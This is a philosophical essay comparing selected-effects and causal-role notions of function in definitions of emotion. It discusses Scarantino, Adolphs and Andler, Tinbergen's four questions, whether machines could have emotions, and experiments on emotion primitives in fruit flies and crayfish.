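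Not every failure conflicts with Cummins's definition, however. A failing heart may pump well enough if the patient takes medication, so it has a capacity to pump, though not in ordinary conditions. Likewise, the hiker may be unable to move until a friend grabs her arm, and then her fear may drive her down the trail as fast as anyone's. We can reasonably say that her fear can protect her, but only with unusual help. A fear that could not protect her in any circumstances would still be a problem for the definition.

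### Survival, goals and self-maintenance

Some philosophers agree that functions don't require a history of selection, but don't want to leave the choice of capacity open. Boorse ties functions to goals. A system has a goal in this sense if it adjusts its behavior to reach the same result when circumstances change, even if it doesn't intend that result. A body does this when it keeps its temperature steady. An organism's goals include surviving and reproducing, so fear has a function if it contributes to those. The Brains Blog's *Rethinking Biological Functions* discusses a newer version based on what traits of a given type regularly contribute, so that a defective trait can share the function of its type.

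According to John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter's propensity theory, a trait has a function if it now disposes its owner to survive and reproduce in its natural habitat. The theory is forward-looking, so even the first animal to freeze at the sight of a predator had a state with a function. Bigelow and Pargetter appeal to the future to separate a trait's present function from its origin, but Godfrey-Smith rejects their theory because he thinks an appeal to recent selection already does this.

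Both restrictions exclude the unwelcome function in the phobia case, since avoiding every dog for thirty years contributes little to survival. But Cummins had already argued that contributing to survival is neither sufficient nor necessary for being a function. Adrenaline speeds up metabolism, which helps overweight people lose harmful fat, but nobody thinks this is its function. And if flying stopped helping pigeons survive, their wings would still have the function of enabling flight.

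His second point also applies to the islanders who still fear snakes even though their island has none. The fear no longer improves their chances in their own habitat, so it seems to have no function on the propensity theory, just as it had none on Griffiths's version of the selected-effects account. This result is odd, and dropping history doesn't avoid it. By Cummins's definition the fear does have a function, because the islanders would still be able to escape a snake if they met one.

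The organizational account instead restricts functions to traits that help maintain a living organisation that in turn maintains them (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, 2009, *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*). The heart, for example, sends blood to the lungs and gut, which supply the oxygen and nutrients that keep the heart alive. The system must also have distinct parts that do different things. This excludes a candle flame, although the flame keeps itself going by melting the wax it burns.

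On this account, fear has a function only if it is part of such a loop. Fear is part of one when it gets an animal away from danger and so preserves the body that feeds the animal's brain. The woman's phobia also forms a loop, since her fear makes her avoid dogs and avoiding dogs preserves her fear. But avoiding dogs doesn't build or feed the brain cells involved, so this loop is presumably not enough to give her fear a function.

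Emotions that benefit somebody else are harder for this account to explain. A mother who is afraid for her child may run into a burning house, which does nothing to maintain her own body. *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* (Saborido, Mossio and Moreno 2011) argues that reproductive traits have functions because they help to maintain an organisation that continues from parents to offspring. Parental fear could have a function in the same way. Garson objects that the account still assigns functions too widely, because many simple non-living systems also seem to meet its conditions.

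Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, expect the opposite. They allow that ecosystems might have the required organisation, but think it highly unlikely that anything outside biology does. If they are right, a robot that fled from danger exactly as the hiker does, but relied on engineers for power and repairs, would have no state with the function of fear. Someone who wants to deny that machines have emotions could therefore replace premise 2 of the argument from history with the claim that only self-maintaining systems have functions. That argument would be weaker in one respect, because engineers might some day build a machine that maintains itself, but they can't give it an evolutionary past.

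## Which notion of function do definitions of emotion use?

Theorists who define emotions by their functions often don't say which notion of function they mean. One test is to delete every reference to selection from a definition and see whether the rest could still identify emotions. If it could, selection may only explain why emotions exist. But a theorist might still consider selection essential to the definition, so what each theorist says about the definition matters too.

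### States for situations that keep coming back

Nesse and Ellsworth (2009), in *Evolution, Emotions, and Emotional Disorders*, define emotions as "modes of functioning, shaped by natural selection" that coordinate a person's responses to situations that recurred over evolutionary time. They state that an evolutionary approach defines emotions by how they came to exist, rather than by physiology, experience or facial expression. A state that worked like fear but was not shaped by natural selection would therefore not count as an emotion. Yet the definition would still be usable without its references to the past. An emotion would then be a mode of functioning that coordinates a person's responses to a recurring kind of challenge.

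On this view, selection makes a state an emotion, but no single function makes it fear rather than anger. Nesse and Ellsworth distinguish emotions by the situations in which each gave an advantage. Meeting a snake and meeting a bear are similar situations that call for similar responses, so fear of snakes overlaps with fear of bears. They compare an emotion to a setting on an electronic keyboard that adjusts the pitch, volume and rhythm together to suit the blues or a tango. Premise 1 of the argument from history, that a state's function makes it an emotion, fits this view only loosely. But one could restate the premise in terms of a history of selection, and the conclusion about AI would still follow if only evolutionary selection counts.

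Cosmides and Tooby (2000), in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Emotions*, think the mind contains many specialised programs, some of which interfere with each other. For example, an animal's program for falling asleep would interfere with evading a lion that is stalking it. They define an emotion as "a superordinate program whose function is to direct" the others, turning some on and others off. On their account, selection produced such programs for situations that recurred among our ancestors, had a reliable structure, gave recognisable cues, required coordination and made mistakes seriously harmful.

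One of their examples is the fear of being stalked. A woman walking alone at night hears a rustle in the bushes. Her hearing sharpens, she stops feeling hungry, and she needs less evidence than usual to react as if someone were there. A tree or closet that she would normally ignore now looks like a hiding place. Blood leaves her digestive tract, and she may find that she can't speak.

It is unclear whether Cosmides and Tooby's definition makes fear depend on its evolutionary history. They call emotions adaptations, and say that emotion programs create states that worked well for our ancestors, whatever those states do now. That sounds like a selected-effects function. But they also allow that a person might be afraid without being aware of it, because they define fear by the characteristic configuration of the person's mental mechanisms. Researchers could check for that configuration without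 knowing anything about the person's ancestors. Cosmides and Tooby probably see no conflict, since they hold that only natural selection can build functional organisation into organisms. But that claim leaves open whether machines could have emotions, and they compare emotions to computer programs that control other programs.

Keltner and Gross (1999), in *Functional Accounts of Emotions*, define emotion and function separately. They define emotions, without mentioning selection, as "episodic, relatively short-term, biologically based patterns" of perception, experience, physiology, action and communication that occur in response to particular challenges and opportunities. Their definition of function mostly follows Wright's, on which a trait's function is a consequence that helps to explain the trait's origin and development. Restoring just relations is supposedly the function of anger,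 whereas the larger phone bills and furious house-cleaning it may lead to are accidents. The explanation need not be evolutionary, because they allow that socialisation and culture can also shape an emotion to have certain effects. They also cite Cummins for the idea that functions benefit the system that contains the trait, although his definition doesn't require this.

Much of the evidence that Keltner and Gross recommend concerns present effects. For example, couples who feel less jealousy are more likely to break up, which fits the hypothesis that jealousy protects relationships. This is fairly direct evidence of jealousy's causal role, but by itself it is weak evidence of what selection favoured. In a later passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Emotion*, Keltner and two colleagues write that emotions "have the hallmarks of adaptations", such as being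 efficient and coordinated. Here too, they infer selection from how emotions work.

### Two men run from a tiger

Scarantino, in *The Motivational Theory of Emotions*, argues that beliefs and desires don't make an action emotional. In his example, a tiger escapes at a circus and two men run away, a bank employee and a soldier who has learned not to become afraid. Both believe that the tiger is dangerous, want to avoid danger and expect running to work, but only the bank employee is afraid.

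The soldier lacks *control precedence*, a notion that Scarantino takes from the psychologist Nico Frijda. People have many tendencies to act that aren't emotions, such as a tendency to order spicy food in Thai restaurants. In *Motivational Theories of Emotions in Philosophy and Affective Science*, Scarantino distinguishes four features of a tendency with control precedence. It interrupts whatever else the person is doing, makes him search for ways to reach its goal, and prepares his body and mind for action while shutting out other goals. Once he has started to act, it tends to persist despite interruptions. Control precedence comes in degrees, and a nervous speaker facing a hostile crowd has less of it than a man facing a tiger.

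Scarantino defines an emotion as "a prioritizing action control system" with the function of achieving a certain goal in a certain kind of situation. He says he means "function" in the etiological sense, also called the selected-effects sense. Fear has the function of achieving safety in the presence of danger, and anger that of removing an obstacle in response to an offence. The system usually works by producing tendencies with control precedence, though it can also produce reflexes, such as recoiling from an object that suddenly looms.

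In Scarantino's view, selection produces emotions as solutions to *fundamental problems*, which have four marks:

1. They have recurred, reliably and recognisably, in the natural or cultural history of the species.
2. Solving them requires complex coordination between several response systems.
3. No single coordinated response solves them in all circumstances.
4. Failing to deal with them properly has high personal costs.

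The list resembles Cosmides and Tooby's, but the third mark is new. It explains why fear produces a flexible urge to get to safety instead of one fixed reaction, since running, hiding and shutting a door each work in different circumstances. The first mark also allows for cultural selection. Scarantino suggests that guilt could have evolved culturally to repair damaged relationships, and gratitude to maintain cooperation among unrelated people. An emotion could then have a selected-effects function even if natural selection never favoured it.

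Scarantino doesn't expect these solutions to match everyday categories exactly. In *Explicating Emotions* (2005), he even proposed a new word, "umotion", for a revised concept that would serve psychology better. His definition is prescriptive, so showing that ordinary speakers don't care about selection would not refute it.

Without the selected function, Scarantino's definition is close to Frijda's, in which an emotion is a readiness to act that has control precedence. Frijda thought evolution had shaped the systems behind these states, but he identified emotions with the states themselves. His definition distinguishes the bank employee from the soldier just as well, because control precedence depends on what is happening in each man now.

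Adding selection history gives Scarantino a standard of error. A tendency to avoid teddy bears is not defective in itself, but a fear of teddy bears is defective if fear has the function of getting people to safety in the presence of danger. He also uses the function to explain what an emotion is about. If a causal-role theorist could find a standard of error elsewhere, the definition would have much less need to appeal to selection.

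Critics also object that the theory seems to count hunger as an emotion, since severe hunger takes over attention and action too. Scarantino could accept this, or reply that hunger differs from emotions, for example by coming in cycles. The objection and both replies are about how hunger works, not about its history.

### Interrupts, rewards and synchronised parts

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, also grouped hunger with fear. In 1967 he argued that a system with many goals and limited attention needs an interrupt system to survive. The interrupt system detects urgent needs and replaces the current goal when one arises. A loud noise, intense hunger or the memory of a vicious insult might trigger it. Simon saw a "close connection" between this system and much of what people call emotional behaviour. Scarantino reports that Simon concluded any information-processing system,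 including a computer, could have emotional controls.

A definition of emotion based on Simon's idea would need only the causal-role notion of function, but it would probably be too broad. A laptop that stops a download to save its files when the battery runs low has an interrupt system, and hardly anyone would say that it's afraid. Simon claimed only that emotion and interrupt systems are connected.

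In *What are Emotional States and Their Functions?*, the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls (2018) defines emotions as "states elicited by rewards and punishers that have particular functions". A reward is anything an animal will work for, and a punisher is anything it will escape from or avoid. The sound of a bus approaching fast causes fear, and the end of a pain causes relief. When an expected reward doesn't arrive, a person may become angry if she can do something about it and sad if she can't. The functions he lists include preparing the body for action, motivating behaviour, communicating, strengthening social bonds and helping to store memories.

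These are all things that emotions do now. Rolls uses natural selection to explain why animals work this way. In his account, genes specify goals, such as food, and the animal can learn any action that achieves them, whereas for reflexes genes specify particular movements. Someone could reject this explanation and keep the definition. Rolls mentions only animals when he defines rewards, but working to obtain something doesn't seem to require an evolutionary past.

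The psychologists Klaus Scherer and Ira Roseman both think that emotions arise from appraisals, which are evaluations of how an event bears on a person's concerns. Scherer defines an emotion as an episode in which most or all of an organism's five subsystems change in a synchronised way because it has evaluated an event as important to its concerns. The subsystems evaluate events, regulate the body, direct action, express reactions, and produce feelings by monitoring what is going on. Appraisals cause these changes directly, without a program to coordinate them. If a person appraises an event as beyond her control, for example, her heart slows and her posture slumps. When enough such changes line up, she has an emotion. Anger is a pattern of changes common enough for people to have named it. According to Scarantino, Scherer thinks the function of the synchronisation is to organise action,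 which seems to be a causal-role function.

Roseman proposes that evolution shaped a program to select whichever response tended to be most adaptive. If a person appraises an event as unwelcome and uncertain, the program produces fear. If she thinks that someone else caused it and that she has the power to deal with it, the program produces anger.

Scherer and Roseman therefore disagree about evolution's role in producing emotions. But Roseman defines an emotion as a "syndrome" of thoughts, feelings, bodily changes, expressions, readiness to act and goals, without mentioning where the syndrome comes from. Leaving feelings aside, a machine could satisfy this definition if engineers programmed it to produce the same syndrome. Adolphs and Andler identify their functional states by present causes and effects, so these states don't require an evolved program either.

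### Shared ancestry instead of shared function

The philosopher Paul Griffiths classifies some emotions by their history, but not by what selection favoured them for. Biologists call two traits *homologous* if both derive from the same trait in a common ancestor, and *analogous* if they are alike because they do the same job. A bat's wing is homologous to a human arm, although they do different jobs, but only analogous to a fly's wing.

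Griffiths wants categories that let researchers reliably predict what some members are like from what they learn about others. Homologous traits tend to share detailed inherited structure, whereas selection can produce the same effect by very different means. In *Evo Devo meets the mind*, he complains that evolutionary psychologists have neglected homology in favour of adaptive function. According to *Emotions and Natural Kinds*, he thinks the best-supported category of emotions is affect programs, which are brief, automatic and coordinated sets of responses found in all cultures.

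*Griffiths Chapter 3*, a University of Vermont course page on Griffiths's work, notes that the same facial expression can have different functions in humans and other primates and still belong to homologous affect programs. Human fear and chimpanzee fear could be the same emotion even if selection came to favour them for different effects. Homology also explains why the hiker who is too frightened to run is still afraid. She is in the kind of state she inherited from her ancestors, whether or not it protects her.

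Suppose octopuses evolved a state that gets them away from predators, and it arose separately from fear in vertebrates. This state would have the same selected-effects function as human fear but wouldn't be homologous to it, so Griffiths would put it in a different category. He would have to do the same with a state that engineers built, however closely it resembled fear.

Critics reply that biologists also classify by function. Ecologists can make useful predictions about predators, for example, even though the category includes both spiders and hawks. Whether to classify by homology or function seems to depend on which discoveries one hopes to extend. Homology is a good guide to how a brain produces fear, while function is a better guide to what any threatened animal has to do.

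Griffiths applies homology to only some of the states people call emotions. *Is Emotion a Natural Kind* argues that the word "emotion", like "jade", does not pick out a single kind of thing, but covers affect programs, "socially sustained pretences" and other states that need separate theories. A lack of shared ancestry would therefore rule out affect programs in a machine, but not necessarily the other states.

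The table applies each definition to a system that did not evolve, setting aside whether the system feels anything.

| Definition of an emotion | What the definition requires | Could a system that did not evolve have one? |
|---|---|---|
| Nesse and Ellsworth: a mode of functioning that natural selection shaped for a recurring situation | A history of selection, but not one function per emotion | No |
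| Cosmides and Tooby: a superordinate program that directs other programs | Selected effects, or only a causal role if the configuration is enough | No on the first reading, yes on the second |
| Keltner and Gross: a short-term, biologically based pattern of response | Neither notion, though their account of function is mainly historical | Not unless it is biological |
| Scarantino: a system that prioritises a goal, with the function of achieving it in a certain kind of situation | Selected effects, from natural or cultural selection | Only if some other selection process gave its states functions |
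| Simon: the working of an interrupt system (if taken as a definition) | Causal role | Yes |
| Rolls: a state that rewards or punishers elicit and that has certain functions | Causal role | Yes, if "animal" is not essential |
| Scherer: synchronised changes in most of five subsystems | Causal role | Yes, if it has such subsystems and concerns of its own |
| Roseman: a syndrome of coordinated responses | Causal role, with evolution as an explanation | Yes, if it produces the syndrome |
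| Griffiths: an affect program, or one of several other kinds of state | Common descent for affect programs | No for affect programs, open for the rest |

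## Does knowing why an emotion evolved settle what it is?

Many definitions of emotion come with an account of how natural selection produced emotions, and it can be hard to tell whether the account is part of the definition. Biologists distinguish *proximate explanations*, which describe how a trait works and what triggers it in the individual, from *ultimate explanations*, which describe why the trait evolved or why a population kept it.

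Mayr (1961), in *Cause and Effect in Biology*, illustrated the distinction between ultimate and proximate causes with a warbler that left New Hampshire on the night of 25 August. The ultimate causes are that warblers eat insects and would starve there in winter, and that they have evolved genes that make them migrate in response to certain cues. A screech owl nesting nearby lacks those genes and stays. The proximate causes are that the days had become short enough to make the warbler ready to leave, and that a cold air mass arrived that day.

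Mayr thought biologists often argued needlessly because one side had a proximate cause in mind and the other an ultimate one. Early writers explained the growth of a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land. The physiologist Jacques Loeb pointed out that even the youngest tadpole, which can't live on land, will grow legs if someone feeds it thyroid gland. Both explanations can be correct. In the same way, the hiker ran from the bear because of what happened in her brain, and also because running from predators saved her ancestors. But someone could accept both statements and still not know whether a creature with the same mechanism and a different evolutionary past would be afraid.

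### Four questions about fear

In 1963 Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the biological study of animal behaviour, distinguished four questions about any behaviour. He called them causation, ontogeny, evolution and survival value. Nesse (2019), in *Tinbergen’s four questions*, counts two as proximate and two as evolutionary. For fear, simplified answers might be:

| Question | Kind | Answer for fear |
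|---|---|---|
| How does it work? | Proximate | A shadow looming overhead activates circuits in the midbrain, and the animal freezes or flees |
| How does it develop in the individual? | Proximate | Experience adds new triggers, as when a dog bites a child |
| What is its evolutionary history? | Ultimate | Humans and many other mammals inherited similar fear circuits from common ancestors |
| How does it affect survival and reproduction? | Ultimate | It helps animals to escape predators |

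Even the third answer depends on a view about what fear is. In *What is An Emotion?*, a dialogue by Adolphs, Mlodinow and the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, Adolphs says that the evidence favours shared emotion circuits. Barrett replies that mammals may share circuits for actions such as freezing, but that calling these fear circuits requires a further inference about what the freezing is for.

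The ambiguity in the fourth question matters more here. Nesse puts the question in the past tense, asking how variations in a trait have influenced fitness, so an answer comes close to giving a selected-effects function. Tinbergen often asked about the present. Taborsky (2014), in *Tribute to Tinbergen*, quotes Tinbergen's insistence that the survival value of living species' traits is "just as much open to experimental inquiry" as the causes of their behaviour. Gulls, for example, carry broken eggshells away from the nest after their chicks hatch. Tinbergen and his colleagues laid out eggs with and without broken shells beside them, and predators took more of the eggs near broken shells. This is evidence that removing shells protects the brood now, and it required no data about ancestral gulls.

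Tinbergen suggested starting from survival and asking how an animal manages it. This is a question about causal roles, with survival as the capacity to be explained. *Leveling with Tinbergen*, a 2021 article summarised in Boise State's *Updating Tinbergen*, also treats a behaviour's current function as a consequence, and Tinbergen's other three questions as being about causes on different time scales. If "function" always meant selected effect, the questions about survival value and evolution would overlap. *The Etiological Theory of Function and Niko Tinbergen's Four Questions* therefore proposes an account of function based on fitness rather than history for some areas of evolutionary biology. But Tinbergen's questions were never fully separate. Taborsky points out that survival value helps drive evolution, and that Tinbergen called the scheme "pragmatic rather than logical".

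### Aliens who have never heard of fear

A 2018 exchange in *Emotion Review* took up the ambiguity. In *Investigating Emotions as Functional States Distinct From Feelings*, Adolphs and Andler imagine scientifically skilled aliens who land on Earth with none of our concepts of the mind, including conscious experience. The aliens try to explain how people and animals behave, and they can explain a reflex by linking a stimulus directly to a movement. To explain more complex behaviour, they have to suppose that animals have internal states, because many different stimuli can lead to many different responses. A growl, a smell or a shadow may put an animal into the same state, and the animal may then run, hide or freeze.

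Adolphs and Andler expect one class of these states to correspond roughly to emotions and offer a provisional list of its features. They hold that a state is a particular emotion because of its causal relations to stimuli, behaviour and other mental states, not because of the material that realises it. Scientists can therefore infer an emotion by observing its causes and effects, as the aliens do.

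This sounds like a causal-role account so far, but Adolphs and Andler also think that knowing a state's functional role requires knowing the role's *provenance*, or where it came from. The source may be evolution, learning that builds on evolution, or human engineering. They argue that nobody could use brain recordings alone to work out what a brain state is for, just as nobody could understand a chip designed for computer games only by measuring its circuits.

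They conclude that a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a person, with no past, would have no emotions. It would behave exactly as the person does and claim to have emotions, but it would have no history to determine what any of its states was for. They add that this might change after even a brief interaction with the world.

### Scarantino's dilemma

In his comment on the article, Scarantino objects that Adolphs and Andler can't claim both that the duplicate has no emotions and that the aliens can discover emotions by observing present capacities. If an emotion's functional role depends on present capacities, the duplicate has the person's emotions, because it has all of the person's capacities. If the role depends entirely on past selection, the duplicate has no emotions, but the aliens can't discover anyone else's emotions that way.

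Since an emotion's causal role can differ from its selected-effects function, Scarantino argues that aliens who want to explain behaviour have no reason to care about selection. If the duplicate runs from a bear, its present state explains its running just as well as the hiker's present state explains hers.

Scarantino thinks Adolphs and Andler have conflated two of Tinbergen's questions, what an emotion's current function is and how the emotion evolved. Both deserve answers, but researchers can find the current function without knowing the origin. Scarantino considers this great news for them, because inferring internal states from behaviour is much easier than reconstructing past selection.

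Scarantino's objection is consistent with his own definition, which gives fear a selected-effects function, because he is criticising a combination of claims. He argues that if Adolphs and Andler want emotions to be the internal states that explain behaviour, they need causal roles. A theorist with a different aim could still build evolutionary history into the definition.

The second half of his dilemma is too strong, though. Even if history alone determines a state's function, present capacities can be evidence of that history. A geologist can use scratches on a rock to find out that a glacier passed over it, even though the scratches don't make that true. Likewise, the aliens might learn about past selection by seeing how well fear suits the dangers that animals face. The duplicate would then be a rare case in which usually good evidence was misleading. Adolphs and Andler could say this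 without contradiction, but only if they gave up the idea that present causes and effects make a state fear.

### A frightened rat in a laboratory

Adolphs and Andler reply that they use both notions because each is useful at a different level. At the broadest level, the question is what an emotion is for, and they now say explicitly that the answer is a selected-effects function. At narrower levels, the questions are about causal roles: what computations the emotion involves and how the brain carries them out. The aliens' method usually works because the features they observe reflect the animals' history. But Adolphs and Andler think only history can distinguish an emotion's proper function from its errors.

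Adolphs and Andler give the example of a rat in a conditioning experiment. A researcher typically plays a tone just before giving the rat a shock, and repeats this until the rat freezes at the tone alone. The fear does nothing for the rat's survival in the laboratory, and its function certainly isn't to help the experimenter publish an article. Adolphs and Andler say we can still attribute fear to the rat because this is the state that protected rats in their natural environment. Without some assumption about the past, they argue, we couldn't say what the state's function was.

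Adolphs makes a similar argument in the dialogue with Barrett. A coffee maker can prop up cookbooks, but nobody designed it for that. He thinks there is likewise an objective fact, fixed by evolution, about which of the many effects of a rat's fear are its functions. Barrett answers that scientists have to infer evolved functions too. She asks who is right if one observer takes a freezing animal to be afraid and another takes it to be confused and vigilant. As Adolphs and colleagues present it, her objection is partly about evidence, and a fact about the rat's past could exist even if nobody could establish it. But she is right that researchers who appeal to the past still have to interpret the rat's behaviour.

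The rat is a weaker example than Adolphs and Andler suppose. On Cummins's definition, a state's function depends on what it can contribute to a chosen capacity, and the rat's fear can contribute to its capacity to protect itself even if the cage prevents it from doing so. A researcher could test this without knowing how rats evolved, by giving the rat a way out and seeing whether it learned to leave when it heard the tone. Nor do we need to know how rats evolved to rule out helping someone to publish as a function of fear, because a definition of fear can name self-protection as the relevant capacity.

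History is more useful for identifying malfunctions. Suppose the rat still freezes at the tone months after the shocks have stopped. This might be a fault, or sensible caution in an animal whose ancestors often met the same danger again after a long gap. Facts about the dangers its ancestors faced might settle which it is, but studying the rat's brain wouldn't. But we can ask whether the rat's fear is working as it should only because we already count the rat as afraid. So history could determine when fear malfunctions without being what makes a state fear.

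### Part of fear, or evidence about it?

Like the anatomists whom Amundson and Lauder described, molecular biologists often identify functions without investigating past selection. *In What Sense Does ‘Nothing Make Sense’* (Griffiths 2008) gives the example of a stretch of RNA in the bacterium *E. coli* that controls a gene by binding to a small molecule. Its discoverers used experiments to establish what it does. They presumably assumed that it had evolved by natural selection, but they didn't need to show this first.

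Griffiths also notes that a biologist must work out what a trait contributed in the past before discovering what selection favoured it for. To show that selection favoured fear because it helped animals to escape, a biologist would have to show that frightened ancestors escaped more often. That requires a way of recognising their fear without knowing its selected function. Griffiths still wants biologists to consider evolution, but he thinks the relevant functions are the present contributions that bear on an organism's evolutionary future.

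These points concern how researchers learn about fear, so they don't prove that history is irrelevant to what fear is. Sunburn is by definition caused by sunlight, yet people could recognise it long before anyone understood how sunlight damages skin. A better test is to imagine learning that a state has a different history but works exactly as it does now.

Suppose biologists discovered that freezing and the state behind it had spread among rats because they stopped young rats from straying, and that protection from predators was a side effect. The biologists might change their minds about which responses were malfunctions, but they would hardly conclude that no rat in a conditioning experiment had ever been afraid. By contrast, a doctor would withdraw a diagnosis of sunburn after learning that a chemical had caused the patient's inflammation.

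Nesse and Ellsworth could reply that natural selection would still have produced the rats' state, which is all that their definition requires. That is fair, and a scientific definition needn't follow everyone's reactions to imaginary discoveries. But the reply supports only the general requirement that selection shaped the state, not the claim that one particular selected effect makes the state count as fear.

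Adolphs and Andler seem to treat history sometimes as part of an emotion and sometimes as evidence of one. They say that the duplicate would not have emotions, but then explain that "we would be unable to tell" whether it had any. In their reply, they say that without a history there is no fact about an emotion's proper function, since we can't distinguish functions from errors. But our inability to tell doesn't imply that there is no fact.

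Adolphs and Andler's remark about brief interaction also fits the evidential reading better. If the duplicate spent ten minutes running away from a bear, this would mainly give observers a lot of evidence about the causal roles of its states. But those ten minutes needn't include any selection, and the duplicate would have been running before anyone had learned anything. If such a short history is enough for emotions, Adolphs and Andler can't be requiring a selected-effects function in the usual sense.

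According to the abstract of *Author Reply* (2018), Adolphs and Andler intend their functionalism as a method for investigating emotions, not as a definition or a theory of what exists. A method can give scientists reason to use history where it is available and to avoid guessing about the duplicate, but it can't by itself establish that the duplicate has no emotions. For that, Adolphs and Andler would need to argue that history is part of what an emotion is, and the conditioned rat doesn't show this.

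### Robots and their engineers

Adolphs and Andler don't think an emotion's provenance has to be evolutionary, even if provenance is essential to emotion. They believe robots could in principle have emotions, because the same pattern of causes and effects could exist in very different hardware. To learn what a robot's state was for, they would look to its engineering rather than to evolution. They therefore reject premise 2 of the argument from history, that only evolutionary selection gives a state a function, but they still deny that the duplicate has emotions.

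Mayr drew a related comparison in 1961. He wrote that an animal avoiding a predator acts purposefully because it follows a program, which he identified with the DNA code of the fertilised egg. As far as the animal's behaviour depends on its genetic code, he considered it and a computer programmed to respond appropriately to its inputs equally purposive. He was writing about purpose, not emotion, but he saw no need for a computer to share the animal's evolutionary past to be as purposive as the animal.

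Counting engineering as provenance works best when someone built the state for a reason. Engineers might give a robot an alarm state to stop it from falling down stairs, and that state would have the function of protecting the robot. If a similar state arose as an accidental result of some other part of the design, it might protect the robot just as well, but the engineers' intentions would not give it that function. On the provenance requirement, its function would have to come from another source, such as what the robot had since learned.

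## Can emotions be identified by features observable now?

The aliens whom Adolphs and Andler imagined would have to recognise emotions without knowing an animal's past or asking it how it feels. Anderson and Adolphs (2014), in *A Framework for Studying Emotions Across Phylogeny*, suggested what to look for. They regard an emotion as a central state of the nervous system, which stimuli bring about and which then causes behaviour, bodily changes and sometimes feelings. They think such states share some general features across emotions and species, which they call *emotion primitives*. The main four are:

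| Primitive | What it means | How researchers look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | The state outlasts whatever set it off | Time how long behaviour stays changed after the stimulus ends |
| Scalability | The state comes in degrees | Vary the strength or number of stimuli and measure the response |
| Valence | The state is positive or negative | See whether the animal approaches or withdraws, or learns to prefer or avoid a place where it was in that state |
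| Generalization | Many triggers can cause the state, and it affects many responses, even to unrelated things | Change the trigger or the situation and see whether the effects carry over |

Researchers have to measure these features separately. *Examining affective structure in chickens* points out that one unpleasant event might have mild but lasting effects, and another might have powerful but brief ones.

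A simple reflex lacks most of the primitives. A tap below the kneecap makes the leg kick, and the response ends with the kick. Hardly anything else sets it off, and only the leg moves. Fear, by contrast, has many triggers and can lead to many responses.

Valence does little to distinguish emotions from reflexes, because even a reflex such as pulling a hand off a hot stove is a kind of withdrawal. Persistence is more useful, and Neuroscience News' *How Fear Persists in the Mouse Brain* treats it as the feature that distinguishes an emotional state from a reflex such as jumping at a loud noise. But Adolphs, in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, describes bird courtship rituals that persist and have valence, yet are all-or-none, need specific triggers and follow a fixed pattern. He places these rituals somewhere between reflexes and emotions, and suspects that the exact boundary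 may be "more a matter of convention than scientific discovery".

Anderson and Adolphs also need evidence that a single central state causes the behaviour. They compare such a state to the daily clock in fruit flies. Altering the clock's genes changes many daily rhythms together, whereas altering one of the clock's outputs changes only that output. Interfering with an emotion should likewise change several responses together. The clock passes this test but isn't an emotion, so the test can establish only that some central state exists.

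### Flies under a moving shadow

Gibson and colleagues (2015) looked for the primitives in fruit flies in *Behavioral responses to a repetitive visual threat stimulus express a persistent state*. They kept flies in an enclosed arena and repeatedly passed a dark paddle overhead to imitate a predator. The flies ran faster, hopped and occasionally froze. More passes produced stronger responses. In one recording described in Caltech's *Do Fruit Flies Have Emotions?*, a fly jumped, froze for about five seconds and then escaped.

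The most telling result came from hungry flies gathered on food. A paddle's shadow drove them off, which suggests negative valence and an effect on an unrelated activity, feeding. They ran around the arena for several seconds before returning, whereas a reflex would have let them return immediately. They also stayed away longer when the paddle had passed more often.

Gibson and colleagues modelled this with a *leaky integrator*, a quantity that rises with each stimulus and leaks away in between. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each shadow adds one unit to the fly's alarm, the shadows come too quickly for much to leak away between them, and the alarm then halves every ten seconds. The alarm level *t* seconds after the last of *n* shadows is *n* × (1/2)^(*t*/10). If the fly returns to the food when the level falls to a quarter of a unit, it stays away for 20 seconds after one shadow, 30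 after two, 40 after four and 50 after eight. A single quantity therefore accounts for both persistence and scalability.

Fatigue might also delay a fly's return, but these flies kept running until they went back. A harder question is whether the features belong to one state. Gibson compares primitives to the yellow and red that make up orange, but those colours make orange only when mixed. Similarly, a fly might not have an emotion if its persistence came from one process and its avoidance from another. A model with one internal state fits the behaviour, which is some evidence of such a state but not proof. Interfering with the brain gives stronger evidence. Anderson and Adolphs report that activating or inhibiting a small cluster of fly neurons raised or lowered several distinct aggressive behaviours together.

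*Behavioural and neurogenetic evidence for emotion primitives in the fruit fly Drosophila* (2026) extends the evidence beyond shadows. It used two measures of how flies behaved in an open arena, one of them as a proxy for valence. Positive and negative treatments had opposite effects on that measure, and longer periods of social isolation, sexual deprivation or mechanical shock caused larger changes. Most of the treatments came before the test, so their effects had outlasted them. The weakest part of this evidence is the proxy for valence, which assumes that the way a fly moves around an arena shows whether things are going well or badly for it.

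### Anxious crayfish and angry mice

*Why Protect Decapod Crustaceans Used as Models in Biomedical Research* describes a 2014 experiment in which Fossat and colleagues tested crayfish in a cross-shaped maze with two lit arms and two dark ones. Undisturbed crayfish explored the whole maze, spending slightly more time in the dark. Crayfish first exposed to repeated brief electric fields, strong enough to make them try to escape, spent far less time in the lit arms. After a dose of chlordiazepoxide, a drug that reduces anxiety in humans, shocked crayfish used the lit arms as much as unshocked ones did.

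*Social harassment induces anxiety-like behaviour in crayfish*, a later study using this kind of maze, reports only 50 lux in the lit arms, about as bright as a dim living room, and 10 lux in the dark ones. Each animal spent a minute under an opaque cover in the centre before exploring, and entered the maze only once, so it could not have learned that the lit arms were dangerous. The effects of the stress on the crayfish seem to have carried over to a new place.

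Fossat's result is evidence of persistence, generalization and negative valence, but comparing shocked with unshocked animals can't show whether the state comes in degrees. There is also evidence about the mechanism. According to *Serotonin in Animal Cognition and Behavior*, stress raises serotonin in the crayfish brain, and giving a crayfish serotonin can make it avoid light. Crayfish also have escape responses that Adolphs considers close to reflexes, because a few specific neurons trigger them in an all-or-none way. A crayfish can have both a reflex and something more like an emotion, and the primitives help to distinguish them.

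Researchers call the crayfish's behaviour "anxiety-like". *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions* (2025) explains that the suffix leaves open whether the animal consciously experiences anything.

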